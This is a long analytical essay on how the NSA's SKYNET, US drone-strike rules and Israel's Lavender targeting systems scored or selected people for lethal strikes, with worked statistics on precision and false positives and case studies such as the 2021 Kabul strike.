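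The forest also came too late to have caused thousands of deaths. The strikes began in 2004, and most of the deaths came before June 2012, when the slides still described the forest's results as preliminary. ZME Science wrote that the NSA had used SKYNET to target terrorists "from as early as 2007", which would cover most of the campaign, but this date is probably a misreading. The ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015) lists the second set of slides under 8 January 2007, but those slides contain travel data from November 2011. emptywheel's *January 8, 2007 and NSA’s Sloppy Bureaucracy* (2013) explains that 8 January 2007 is the date of the NSA's classification policy, which the agency stamped on documents it wrote years later. The Intercept's *Erroneous Claims Made About Basic Classification Data* (2015) makes the same point.

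In *Bureaucratic Agency*, Gerwitz (2016) summarised a reply in The Guardian to the Ars Technica article. The reply argued that the method was normal for sifting large datasets, that the couriers were leads and probably not targets, and that the whole programme was an experiment.

The first argument is true but doesn't help the people the method wrongly flags. The second is plausible, since a courier is more useful alive while he can lead to his employers, but an army might also decide to kill him. The third applies better to the forest than to the rest of SKYNET. The second set of slides describes a joint effort by five organisations within the NSA, with data already coming in, and includes sample reports on suspects' travel.

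That set also contains a partial answer to whether humans checked the results, which Mic left open. A "human in the loop" was to evaluate and prioritise the travel reports. The analyst was to look for common routes and meeting places, list the phones present at those places, compare their contacts, check for shared handsets and then repeat the procedure with the phones this turned up.

These checks use the same kind of data as the score. A reporter who goes to meet militants will look suspicious in all of them because he did visit and call them. Repeating the procedure then extends the suspicion to the people he met. A useful review would use a different kind of information, such as Zaidan's broadcasts, which showed where he had been and why.

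How much weight SKYNET's results carried later is unknown. According to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, SKYNET was unlikely to have selected targets alone, and metadata analysis was more likely one of several sources. Jim Treinen, a security researcher quoted by SC Magazine, expected human analysts to make the final decisions, adding "or at least I would hope so". These are reasonable guesses by outsiders. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's detailed questions about how it used the information, and no public document shows a strike that resulted from a SKYNET score alone.

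Gerwitz thought it was a mistake to focus on the algorithm, because doing so implies that a better classifier would solve the problem and draws scrutiny away from the decision to kill people by remote control. He is right that officials made that decision, but the classifier's quality still matters because it influences which people they consider.

A mistaken flag could therefore have contributed indirectly to a death. High-scoring phones that the NSA was not yet watching were obvious candidates for surveillance, and the United States used phone metadata to find people for drone strikes. If the agency began watching a man because of his score, a later strike could have relied on the resulting data. The records that would show whether this ever happened are secret.

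## US drone strikes on patterns of behaviour

In every US strike described here, as far as the public record shows, human analysts predicted who was dangerous without using a learned score or a rule-based system. They worked from phone data, drone video and informants' reports.

Personality strikes targeted named people on a list, while signature strikes relied only on a pattern of behaviour. In UMass Dartmouth's *Q&A on ‘The Drone Papers’ with History Professor Brian Glyn Williams* (2015), the historian gave the example of men carrying weapons into a guest house that terrorists were known to use. Williams thought the vast majority of people killed by drones had died in signature strikes. This is an outsider's estimate, since the government has not published the patterns or a breakdown of deaths by type of strike.

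### From nomination to approval

The fullest official account of the process is the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets*, which covered strikes outside "areas of active hostilities", in places such as Yemen and Somalia. President Obama issued it in secret in 2013, and his administration released a redacted version in 2016.

An agency's lawyers first had to confirm that the person was a lawful target. The agency then wrote a profile that noted any gaps in the intelligence, and the National Counterterrorism Center added its own assessment. Deputies from the main departments considered whether they could "conclude with confidence" that the person posed a continuing, imminent threat to Americans. If the department heads agreed unanimously, the head of the nominating agency could approve the killing after notifying the President. If they disagreed, or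 if the target was a US person, the President decided. Officials were supposed to review every name once a year.

Signature strikes needed less outside review, because an agency could get approval for a plan that described types of target and then nominate particular targets through its own internal process. The rules still required the agency to use all reasonably available means to identify the target.

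A leaked study of strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012 reported similar findings. According to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*, seven decision makers had to approve a strike unanimously. Two independent forms of intelligence had to confirm that the person belonged to an approved group, with no contradictory intelligence. Jurecic (2015), in *What The Intercept Found in “The Drone Papers”*, noted that approving a target took 79 days on average, or 58 excluding one outlier. The approval then lasted 60 days.

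The slow pace suggests that officials did not add names casually. But they reviewed only whether a named person belonged on the target list, and someone else still had to establish from the air, weeks later, that the man on the screen was that person.

### Finding the man on the list

Leaked files on Operation Haymaker, a campaign of raids and airstrikes in north-eastern Afghanistan, show how that worked. Afghanistan was a recognised battlefield, so the 2013 rules didn't apply there, but the campaign used the same drones and phone-tracking methods. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* follows one case.

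On 30 October 2012 the military drew up a request to kill Qari Munib, whom it described as a Taliban subcommander. Before firing, the drone crew needed a signal from his phone or other communications, a continuous video lock, a visual identification within 24 hours of the strike and a low risk to bystanders. The request form had a "confidence level" bar from one to ten, marked between nine and ten. The Intercept describes no software that produced this rating, though it resembles a score.

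Within a week, analysts picked up a signal from a compound where Munib was known to sleep. The drone's camera showed five men there. The analysts matched the signal to one of them, a man in a robe and white cap, and the drone killed him. The military recorded one enemy dead and left open whether he was Munib. Five days after the strike, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition forces had killed Munib in an operation on 8 November. Either NATO disguised a drone strike as a joint operation, or the drone killed someone else.

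Michael Hayden, a former head of both the NSA and the CIA, seems to have been referring to this kind of tracking when he said, "We kill people based on metadata," a remark often quoted in discussions of SKYNET. He said it in April 2014 in a debate on NSA surveillance at Johns Hopkins University, which Jeffery (2014) reported in *Experts discuss issues of privacy and security*. His opponent, the law professor David Cole, had quoted a former NSA lawyer's view that metadata reveal everything about a person's life. Hayden agreed, made the remark, and immediately added, "But that's not what we do with this metadata". ABC News' *Ex-NSA Chief* (2014) took "this metadata" to mean the records of Americans' calls.

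Hayden was defending the domestic programme by contrasting it with the foreign one. His remark is good evidence that phone data helped to kill people but poor evidence that an algorithm selected them, because officials can use a phone's location to direct a drone to a man they have already listed for other reasons. He had also left the CIA in 2009, three years before the SKYNET test.

### The rules since 2013

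Obama's rules required "near certainty" that the target was present and that the strike would not kill or injure non-combatants, but gave no percentage for either. They defined non-combatants to exclude anyone who could lawfully be attacked as part of an enemy force, so the protection depended on the analysts' judgement of who was a fighter. If analysts mistook a farmer for a fighter, a strike could kill him while they believed that it followed the rule.

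The government could also exempt a place from the rules entirely. In 2016 it declared the Libyan city of Surt an area of active hostilities, and the Pentagon carried out 420 airstrikes there in the following months, according to Lawfare's *Annals of the Trump Administration #8*.

President Trump replaced Obama's rules in 2017 with the *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets*. President Biden replaced those in October 2022 with the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*.

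| | Obama, 2013 | Trump, 2017 and since January 2025 | Biden, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must pose the threat | The person or target attacked | The group to which the target belongs | The person attacked |
| Who approves a named person | The agency head if all departments agree, otherwise the President | Whoever the approved campaign plan authorises | The President |
| People whose names are unknown | Allowed under an approved plan | Plans need not separate them from named targets | Only with a special exception from the President |
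| Certainty that the target is present | Near certainty | Unclear, because the published text is partly blacked out | Near certainty |
| Certainty that non-combatants are safe | Near certainty | Near certainty, though a plan may propose exceptions | Near certainty, unless the President grants an exception |

All three versions required near certainty about non-combatants, but the 2017 rules moved the threat test from the person to the group, which was probably a bigger change than it looks. An ordinary member of an approved group could then be a target without posing any particular threat to Americans. This made many more people eligible and left analysts to decide membership on thinner evidence.

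Trump rescinded Biden's policy on 30 January 2025 and restored his own. The next month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive giving commanders more freedom to choose targets. An official quoted in Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025) said that military leaders had found White House approval too slow for targets who might soon move. Another told CBS News that the new approach could weaken terrorist groups faster but raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

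The 2017 rules are still in force, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). The report also describes boat strikes in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific against drug-trafficking groups the government has designated as terrorists, which the President ordered under his constitutional powers.

### Who the strikes killed

Between January 2012 and February 2013, Haymaker airstrikes killed 219 people, and the military counted at least 35 "jackpots", its word for intended targets. The Intercept also obtained figures that compare airstrikes with ground raids over five months of 2012.

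| Five months of 2012 | Airstrikes | Raids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations | 27 | 27 |
| Intended targets killed or captured | 19 | 13 |
| People killed | 155 | 2 |
| People captured | not listed | 61 |
| Success rate as the military calculated it | 70% | 48% |

The military divided the number of intended targets by the number of operations, so a strike that killed one target and nine other people counted as a complete success. About 12% of the people killed were intended targets, which is the source of the claim that nearly nine in ten were not.

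Jurecic called that reading misleading. If these were personality strikes, most of the others died because they were near the target, for instance in his convoy, and were probably fighters too. Unidentified fighters, unlike civilians, are lawful targets.

She is right that the 12% doesn't measure how many of the dead were fighters, but her convoy example doesn't cover every strike. The 27 strikes hit 19 targets, so at least eight killed no confirmed target. If the target wasn't there, being near his supposed location is not evidence that someone was a fighter.

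The military's labels cannot show how many of the dead were civilians. The Intercept's source, who had worked on such missions, said that the military recorded a dead man of fighting age as an enemy killed in action unless evidence proved otherwise. If so, this rule would keep almost all false positives out of the data. Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan on contract for the US military, found drone strikes ten times more likely to kill civilians than strikes by conventional aircraft. He partly blamed the camera's narrow view, which he compared to looking through a soda straw.

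Official and independent counts diverge outside Afghanistan too. Global News' *US releases conditions for lethal drone strikes* reports that in 2016 the government acknowledged up to 116 civilian deaths from counterterrorism strikes in Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya between 2009 and 2015. For the same period, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which counts from press reports and field investigations, had recorded between 380 and 801. The government could use secret intelligence about who the dead were, but it seldom interviewed witnesses, whose accounts the Bureau could use.

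The latest official figures cover all US military operations, not only drones. According to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), the Pentagon attributed all 153 civilian deaths it reported for 2025 to three airstrikes in Yemen, during a campaign against the Houthi movement. The Pentagon did not visit the sites or conduct interviews. It was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen when it wrote its report. Airwars put the campaign's civilian death toll at 258 or more. Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, concluded that the military had not accounted for dozens of victims.

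The total also omits about 120 people killed on boats that year. Some legal experts regard them as civilians whom the United States killed illegally.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians at the airport. Three days later a US drone killed ten civilians in the courtyard of a house about three kilometres away. The drone strike is the best-documented mistake of the campaign, and no scoring system is known to have been involved.

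General Kenneth McKenzie, who led U.S. Central Command, described the day at a press briefing (2021). In the 36 hours beforehand, his forces had received more than 60 reports of threats, some conflicting. One recurring report was that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, would use a white Toyota Corolla. Up to six drones were watching a compound that the military linked to the group. At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla pulled up there, and the drones followed it for eight hours.

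The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a Californian aid group, Nutrition and Education International. He was giving colleagues lifts and running errands.

| What the analysts saw | How they read it | What it probably was |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A white Corolla | The car in the threat reports | The commonest model of car in Afghanistan |
| Someone handing over a computer bag | A bomb, since the airport attacker had used a similar bag | A laptop bag from Ahmadi's boss |
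| Men carefully loading containers | Explosives | Water for Ahmadi's home, where the supply was unreliable |
| A man approaching the parked car | An accomplice | Ahmadi's cousin |
| A large fireball after the missile hit | Proof of explosives in the car | Gas from a propane tank |

Most of these explanations come from Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, and the one about the propane tank comes from McKenzie. Intelligence that a cell leader was dropping off supplies also arrived at about the time Ahmadi and his passengers were unloading bags and jugs. Analysts judged one package to be explosive because of its size and "careful handling", according to a military report quoted in Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike*.

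An invented calculation shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a car has a 1% chance of carrying a bomb, and its driver does five things that each fit the threat. If a bomber is three times as likely as an innocent driver to do each of them, and the acts are independent, the chance rises to about 71%. If a bomber is only 1.2 times as likely, it rises to about 2.5%. Carrying bags and jugs around Kabul is surely closer to the second case, so the many observations made over eight hours of watching added little evidence.

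At 4:53 p.m., two minutes after Ahmadi parked at home, the drone fired one Hellfire missile into the car. CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war, listed the dead as Ahmadi; his sons Zamir, 20, Faisal, 16, and Farzad, 10; his cousin Naser, 30; and five children aged two to seven.

The strike cell, the team in Qatar that ordered the attack, thought the courtyard contained no civilians. Video from two minutes before the launch shows a child there. Just Security cites press reports that CIA analysts had noticed children, but their warning did not reach the cell in time. The cell also did not know that one of Ahmadi's stops was an aid group's office.

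The military had needed only "reasonable certainty", because it classed the strike as self-defence. Biden's stricter policy the following year also exempted self-defence, so it would not have required near certainty either.

General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous" three days later. Yet the military had known of civilian casualties by 2 a.m. the morning after the strike, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023). McKenzie admitted the mistake on 17 September, after The New York Times had reconstructed Ahmadi's day from security camera footage and witness accounts.

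The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. He found confirmation bias (the tendency to read new information as support for existing beliefs) and communication failures, but no violation of law, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He thought the intelligence had probably been sound and the error was linking it to that house and that car. One of his recommendations was to place people with the strike team whose job is to question its conclusions, according to Army Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021).

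Said left decisions about discipline to the commanders. They recommended none, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved their recommendations in December, as Baldor (2021) reported in *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians*. McKenzie had said that he was "fully responsible", but he faced no penalty either.

Said called Kabul a unique case because the cell had hours instead of days. Just Security disagreed, arguing that the whole programme relies on watching people from the air and inferring what they are doing. An earlier case supports that objection. Airwars describes a US strike on 11 May 2017, in the campaign against Islamic State, that the military justified by the speed of a vehicle. Officials who reviewed the video afterwards quickly saw that the two people killed were children.

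### Suing over a target list

Anyone who sues over a US target list faces three legal barriers. The plaintiff needs standing, meaning an injury of their own that the defendant caused or is about to cause and that a court can remedy. Under the political-question doctrine, judges leave some decisions to the President and Congress. The state-secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence whose release would harm national security, and a court can dismiss a case that cannot proceed without that evidence.

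The first major suit began in 2010, after the press reported that the government had approved the killing of Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American cleric in Yemen whom it accused of helping to lead al-Qaeda's branch there. His father, Nasser, asked a federal court in Washington to forbid the killing. Judge John Bates dismissed the case that December. He held that the father lacked standing, because nothing showed that the son wanted to sue or was unable to. He also held that whether a particular person abroad was dangerous enough to kill was a political question. He therefore did not need to rule on the government's claim of state secrets.

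A drone strike killed two Americans, Anwar al-Aulaqi and Samir Khan, on 30 September 2011. Two weeks later another strike killed al-Aulaqi's 16-year-old son, Abdulrahman, whom the government said it had not targeted.

Relatives of the three men then sued the responsible officials for damages. Standing was no longer a problem, and in April 2014 Judge Rosemary Collyer rejected the argument that the case was a political question. She found it plausible that the government had denied Anwar al-Aulaqi due process, but dismissed the case because Congress had created no right to damages for such a killing and she would not create one in a matter of national security. She held that the other two men had no constitutional claim because the officials had not meant to kill them.

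Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera bureau chief whom SKYNET had ranked highly, sued in 2017 with Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist working in rebel-held Syria. Both believed they were on a US target list and asked the court to order their removal. Kareem said he had narrowly escaped five airstrikes in the summer of 2016.

In June 2018 Collyer dismissed Zaidan's claims for lack of standing, because the leaked slides showed that the NSA suspected him, but it was speculation that anyone had approved him for killing. She let part of Kareem's case proceed, including his claim that a citizen is entitled to notice and a chance to respond before his own government tries to kill him. The two men could not rely on the White House's rules alone, because the 2013 and 2017 versions both state that they create no rights enforceable in court.

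The government then claimed that whether it had targeted Kareem was a state secret. Collyer accepted this in September 2019 and dismissed the remaining claims. In January 2021 the D.C. Circuit held that Kareem lacked standing after all and ordered the case dismissed on that ground instead. Several armed forces were bombing that part of Syria, and the judges found that the facts he alleged did not make it plausible that the United States had fired the missiles or aimed them at him.

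Kareem lacked facts that only the government could supply, and it had already refused to supply them. An American on the No Fly List at least learns that something is wrong when an airline refuses to board him, and he can now demand a letter confirming that he is listed. No agency will confirm to a person that he is on a target list, and the 2014 ruling means his family cannot expect damages after his death.

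## Lavender: Israel's scoring of people in Gaza

Six Israeli intelligence officers say that in Gaza in the autumn of 2023, Israel's army came close to killing people because of a score alone. They described Lavender, a machine-learning system that scored almost everyone in the territory by how closely they resembled known militants. No public document shows that the United States ever killed anyone because of a score alone.

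The six officers spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for *'Lavender'* (2024), which the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine published that April with Local Call, its Hebrew-language sister site. All six had served in the war and said they had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. Abraham also had slides and video of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli officer described such a system. But the article's account of how the army used Lavender during the war depends almost entirely on the six officers.

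### Finding the junior members

In earlier wars in Gaza, the officers said, the army bombed a man in his family home only if he was a senior commander. Analysts built each case by hand, checking the evidence of his rank, finding his address and working out when he was home. After Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023 and abducted about 240, the army extended this policy to every member of Hamas's military wing, which meant tens of thousands of cases. The army had not routinely tracked junior members before the war, so it often did not know who they were.

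Lavender was meant to find members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Its makers gave it data on known members, and it learned which features they had in common. It then rated nearly all of Gaza's 2.3 million people from 1 to 100. Yossi Sariel took command of Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the NSA, in 2021. That year he published a book under a pen name with a short guide to building such a machine. His examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

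A high rating from Lavender did not necessarily mean that a person was likely to be a militant. A score of 80 means an 80% chance only if about 80% of the people who score 80 are militants, and nobody has reported testing whether they are.

Officers chose the score at which a person became a target, and they changed it often. B., a senior officer, said that when they ran out of targets they attacked at a lower threshold, because their superiors kept shouting for more. At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people. When the threshold was low, Lavender also marked police officers and civil defence workers, who do rescue work, and B. thought it would be a shame to waste bombs on them.

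Lavender was one of several programs, and press reports often confuse them.

| Tool | What it produced | How it worked, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lavender | People, as suspected militants | Machine learning, with a score for each person |
| The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) | Buildings and other physical targets, such as tunnels and rocket launchers | Machine learning, combining hundreds of predictive algorithms |
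| Where's Daddy? | An alert when a marked person entered his home | Tracking software, with no reported learning |
| Civilian estimates | The expected number of civilians in a building | A fixed calculation from pre-war residents and the share who had fled |

The army's former chief of staff, Aviv Kohavi, boasted that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel produced 100 a day, according to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation. The Post's sources described the Gospel as an umbrella system that also took in estimates from other algorithms, so the tools may be less distinct than the table implies.

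### What "10% wrong" means

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and judged that it was right about 90% of them. The army then let officers adopt its lists wholesale, according to the sources.

The check covered only people the system had flagged, so the 90% figure is the system's precision. If that rate held for the whole list, the system wrongly flagged about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it.

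The 10% is often quoted as an error rate, but it is not a false positive rate. Some 2.25 million Gazans were not militants, so 3,700 wrong flags would be a false positive rate of about 0.16%, nearly the same as the 0.18% of SKYNET's first model, whose flags would still almost all have been wrong because couriers were so rare. In Gaza perhaps one person in fifty belonged to an armed group, by the Israeli military's own later count. (Many of the 2.25 million were children, whom the software was unlikely to mark. Among adult men alone, the false positive rate would be about four times higher.)

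Chance variation in the sample matters little. If the staff checked 300 people, the 95% range for precision is roughly 86% to 93%, or between 2,500 and 5,000 people wrongly marked. The changing threshold is a bigger problem, because the 90% precision applies only to the threshold in force when the staff drew the sample. Lowering the threshold would normally reduce precision.

Precision also varies within a list. Suppose, hypothetically, that the 20,000 highest-scoring people on the list of 37,000 include 600 mistakes. If the whole list is 90% right, the other 17,000 must include 3,100 mistakes, or 18%. An officer who knows only that the list is 90% right will trust a name near the bottom as much as one near the top.

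### Who counted as a militant

It isn't clear what the staff counted as a correct answer. +972 Magazine describes the check as testing whether people were affiliated with Hamas, but elsewhere says the other 10% were not in its military wing. Hamas governed Gaza, and its employees included police officers and clerks. If the staff accepted any affiliation as correct, fewer than 90% of the marked people were fighters.

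One source asked whether a man counted as a Hamas operative if he helped the group without drawing a salary, or if he had left it years ago. Soldiers must presume that a person is a civilian when there is doubt, and a score does not remove the doubt about men like these.

The same vagueness affected the training data. A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said the scientists used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. The software then looked for more people with similar communications, many of them civilians. Analysts who shared the loose definition would miss this error in a hand check, because they would mark a policeman as a correct result.

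B. said the most common mistake involving phones occurred when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home. The sample seems to have tested whether the person on the list belonged to Hamas. If so, it would have missed cases where someone else had the phone when the bomb fell.

The war probably made the scores less accurate. The Post's sources confirmed that frequently switching addresses and phone numbers could raise a person's score. That may have been a useful clue in peacetime, but within weeks hundreds of thousands of Gazans were fleeing their homes, losing phones and borrowing others. Nobody has reported that the army checked precision again after the first sample.

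### Relatives, empty houses and old locations

The tracking system Where's Daddy? followed thousands of marked people at once and alerted an officer when one went home. The officers said the army preferred to strike people at home because its surveillance could easily link everyone in Gaza to a house. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

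An alert could be hours old when the bomb fell. +972 Magazine reported a case in which the target was at home at 8 p.m. and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then he had moved his family elsewhere, and two other families with children were in the building.

Before a strike, software estimated how many civilians were in the target's house. It took the number of people who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents thought to have left. If that share was half, a house of ten counted as five. To save time, the army did not watch the house to check the estimate, though it had done so in earlier wars.

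Such an estimate can be right on average but wrong about nearly every house it is used for. Suppose ten houses have ten civilians each, and five of the households flee. The software estimates five civilians per house, which is the correct average. But the army strikes only when the marked man is at home, and if he has stayed, his family has probably stayed too, so in this example every house it bombs contains ten civilians.

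The share who had left was uncertain. Human Rights Watch's *Israeli Military's Use of Digital Tools in Gaza* (2024) warned about tools that estimate the number of civilians in an area from phone signals. Israel had cut Gaza's power lines, so people could not charge their phones, and the war had destroyed much of the network. A district could therefore appear empty when many people were still there.

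Officers compared the estimate with a limit set in advance. Two sources said that in the first weeks they were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. B. said that there was almost no limit in the first week, that it then dropped to five, which made it difficult to attack when families were home, and that it later rose again. The limit for a senior commander was sometimes more than 100. Three sources said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save expensive ones, and that the unguided bombs usually brought down the whole house.

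In a hypothetical case, if the army carried out 100 strikes, Lavender was right about 90 of the targets, and each strike killed the marked man and five relatives, 600 people would die, 60 of them in strikes on wrongly marked men.

| Who dies | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Militants correctly marked | 90 |
| Relatives of those militants | 450 |
| Men wrongly marked | 10 |
| Relatives of the wrongly marked men | 50 |

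Of the 510 civilians killed, 60 died because of the software's mistakes. The other 450 would have died even if the software had made no mistakes, because people had decided to bomb junior militants at home and accept the deaths of their families. After the first article appeared, legal and military experts similarly stressed to +972 Magazine that the killing resulted from human decisions.

Analysts working by hand could not have found tens of thousands of junior targets in a few weeks, so without software like Lavender the army could have carried out far fewer of these strikes.

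### The 20-second check

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He only had to check that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks, and he usually did this by listening to a voice. He then had permission to attack, subject to the estimate of civilian deaths. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

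Checking that a target was male could catch some errors. If half of the wrongly marked people were women, the check would remove half of the mistakes and raise precision from 90% to about 95%. But most of them were probably men, since the software looked for people who resembled male fighters. The check could not catch a man marked in error, such as a militant's brother who had been given his phone.

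Experiments have measured people's tendency to defer to machines, known as automation bias, but this only partly explains why the officers followed Lavender. They said the army had asked them to treat its output as an order, without looking at the raw intelligence or the reasons for the score. By contrast, the reviewers of European passenger data had instructions to look for mistakes, and they rejected about four in five flags.

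Some of the sources defended the practice. One argued that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant, so an army has to accept the machine's margin of error. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument is serious, because a grieving analyst with a quota could well be wrong more than one time in ten, though nobody is known to have measured how often the analysts were wrong. But the army could also have had a second analyst check each name, or left the low scorers alone.

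### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected almost all of this. In its reply to The Guardian, which reported the officers' accounts at the same time, the IDF said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources on members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful, and that commanders assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each strike, never by category. It also said that most of the munitions used were precision-guided and that it had no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It accused Hamas of placing its fighters among civilians and using civilians as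 human shields. The six officers agreed that Hamas operated from civilian areas.

The IDF (2024) gave more detail that June in a statement last updated on 19 October 2026. It said that a trained analyst identifies a target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It also said that the Gospel only suggests objects for an analyst to research, that the army regularly updates Lavender and verifies its data, and that nobody may treat a person as a target merely because Lavender lists them. The IDF argued that both tools reduce errors by giving analysts easier access to relevant information.

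Much of the IDF's reply describes rules, while the officers described what happened when commanders relaxed them, so both accounts could be partly true. The IDF's statement that Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives is consistent with the officers' complaint that the army bombed people nobody had confirmed. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), in which legal scholars tried to reconcile the two accounts, observed that the IDF did not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

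The denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture, "Col. Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's data science centre, described software that learned from lists of known militants, rated other people by their similarity to them and ranked the results against a threshold. He said the army had used it in its May 2021 operation in Gaza. He was speaking before the war and had no reason to make the army look bad. He also stressed that people make the final decision.

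### What later reporting confirmed

The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Three of them confirmed that Lavender scored each person on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The Post's sources were mostly anonymous too, and some may have been the same people who spoke to +972, so this is strong but not fully independent support for +972's reporting.

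The Post describes more varied human review, with analysts taking anywhere from three minutes to five hours to vet a target. Before the war, officers needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources or analysts to back up a Lavender prediction, and at the start of the war the army cut this to one. Some poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people with no corroboration, and at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male. One source thought halving the work was acceptable in wartime, but said the problem was that "they sometimes cut all the work".

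So the 20-second check was probably real but not universal. The army could have vetted people more carefully, but this would have slowed the bombing a lot. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the targeting centre. At five hours per person, vetting 37,000 people would take 185,000 hours, or about 11 weeks of eight-hour days for each of those soldiers if they did nothing else, and they also had the Gospel's targets to check. At 20 seconds per person, one soldier could check the whole list in about 206 hours.

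Soldiers also used a check that the six officers did not mention, obtaining live photos of people in their homes and using facial recognition to compare them with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, but they only confirmed that the man in the house was the man on the list. Some soldiers worried that nobody was checking whether he was still an active member.

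Reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm, so a commander who wanted to be more careful with machine predictions could not identify them. Analysts, however, could view the information behind a prediction.

The evidence is strongest for the limits on civilian deaths. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It found that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 people in each strike. The army told the newspaper that it had changed its rules of engagement but had kept to the law, according to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*. Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people.

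The dates of the bombing remain unclear. One of the six officers, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and ended mainly to save bombs. But other sources said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists only about two weeks into the war. Another recalled that the army added everyone Lavender had marked to its tracking systems a few weeks after that. E. may have seen only part of the campaign. The army did not kill everyone on the list of 37,000, since its intelligence staff counted only about 8,900 militants dead in the whole war by May 2025. How many people died because of a Lavender score is unknown.

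### Counting the militants killed

The figure of 8,900 comes from a classified database of Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, published in August 2025 with Local Call and The Guardian, reported that the database listed 47,653 people as active in the two armed groups. The directorate was certain that 7,330 of them were dead and thought another 1,570 probably were. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted 53,000 deaths by then, so 83% of the dead were not among the named militants.

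The magazine's sources pointed out that the database omits fighters whom the army killed but could not name, and people who fought without belonging to either group. Strikes on junior targets could have made this gap larger. The officers said that earlier in the war the army stopped checking whether such strikes had killed the target, so some of the men it killed may still be listed as living. On the other hand, the Health Ministry's total is probably too low, because many bodies are still under rubble. The database would also count a dead man as a militant if the army had wrongly listed him as one.

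The civilian share of the dead depends heavily on the militant count used, but no published count makes militants a majority. The highest, 23,000, came from military sources cited by an Israeli research centre in June 2025, and would put civilians at about 57% of the dead. Some of the higher counts relied on commanders' reports from the field. An intelligence source who had accompanied troops said that "people are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". A source on US strikes in Afghanistan similarly said that the military recorded unidentified dead men as enemies.

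When +972 first asked about the database, the IDF did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, after a request from The Guardian, it called them incorrect without explaining why.

Even an accurate figure for the civilian share of deaths would not reveal Lavender's precision. The 53,000 include people killed by tanks, artillery and infantry, by strikes on buildings the Gospel marked as targets, and by bombs aimed at senior commanders. As the invented example of 100 strikes showed, a system can be right 90% of the time in a campaign where 85% of the dead are civilians.

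### Language models and the archive of phone calls

Software also helped with listening and reading, and mistakes there can affect a person's file long before anyone looks at a score. The Post reported that an internal audit found some Arabic-language tools failed to recognize important slang. Hamas members used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software could not tell coded conversations from talk about fruit.

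Unit 8200 has since worked on its own large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israeli military reservists using expertise gained at Google, Meta and Microsoft*, which reproduces parts of a Guardian report, says the project struggled until the war brought in reservists with experience of building such models. OpenAI had not granted a request to run ChatGPT on the military's secure systems. The IDF declined to answer questions about the model, and there is no public evidence that it proposes targets. It could still help to select people by summarising their intercepted calls, and a confidently worded summary that misreads a joke is harder to spot than a bad translation.

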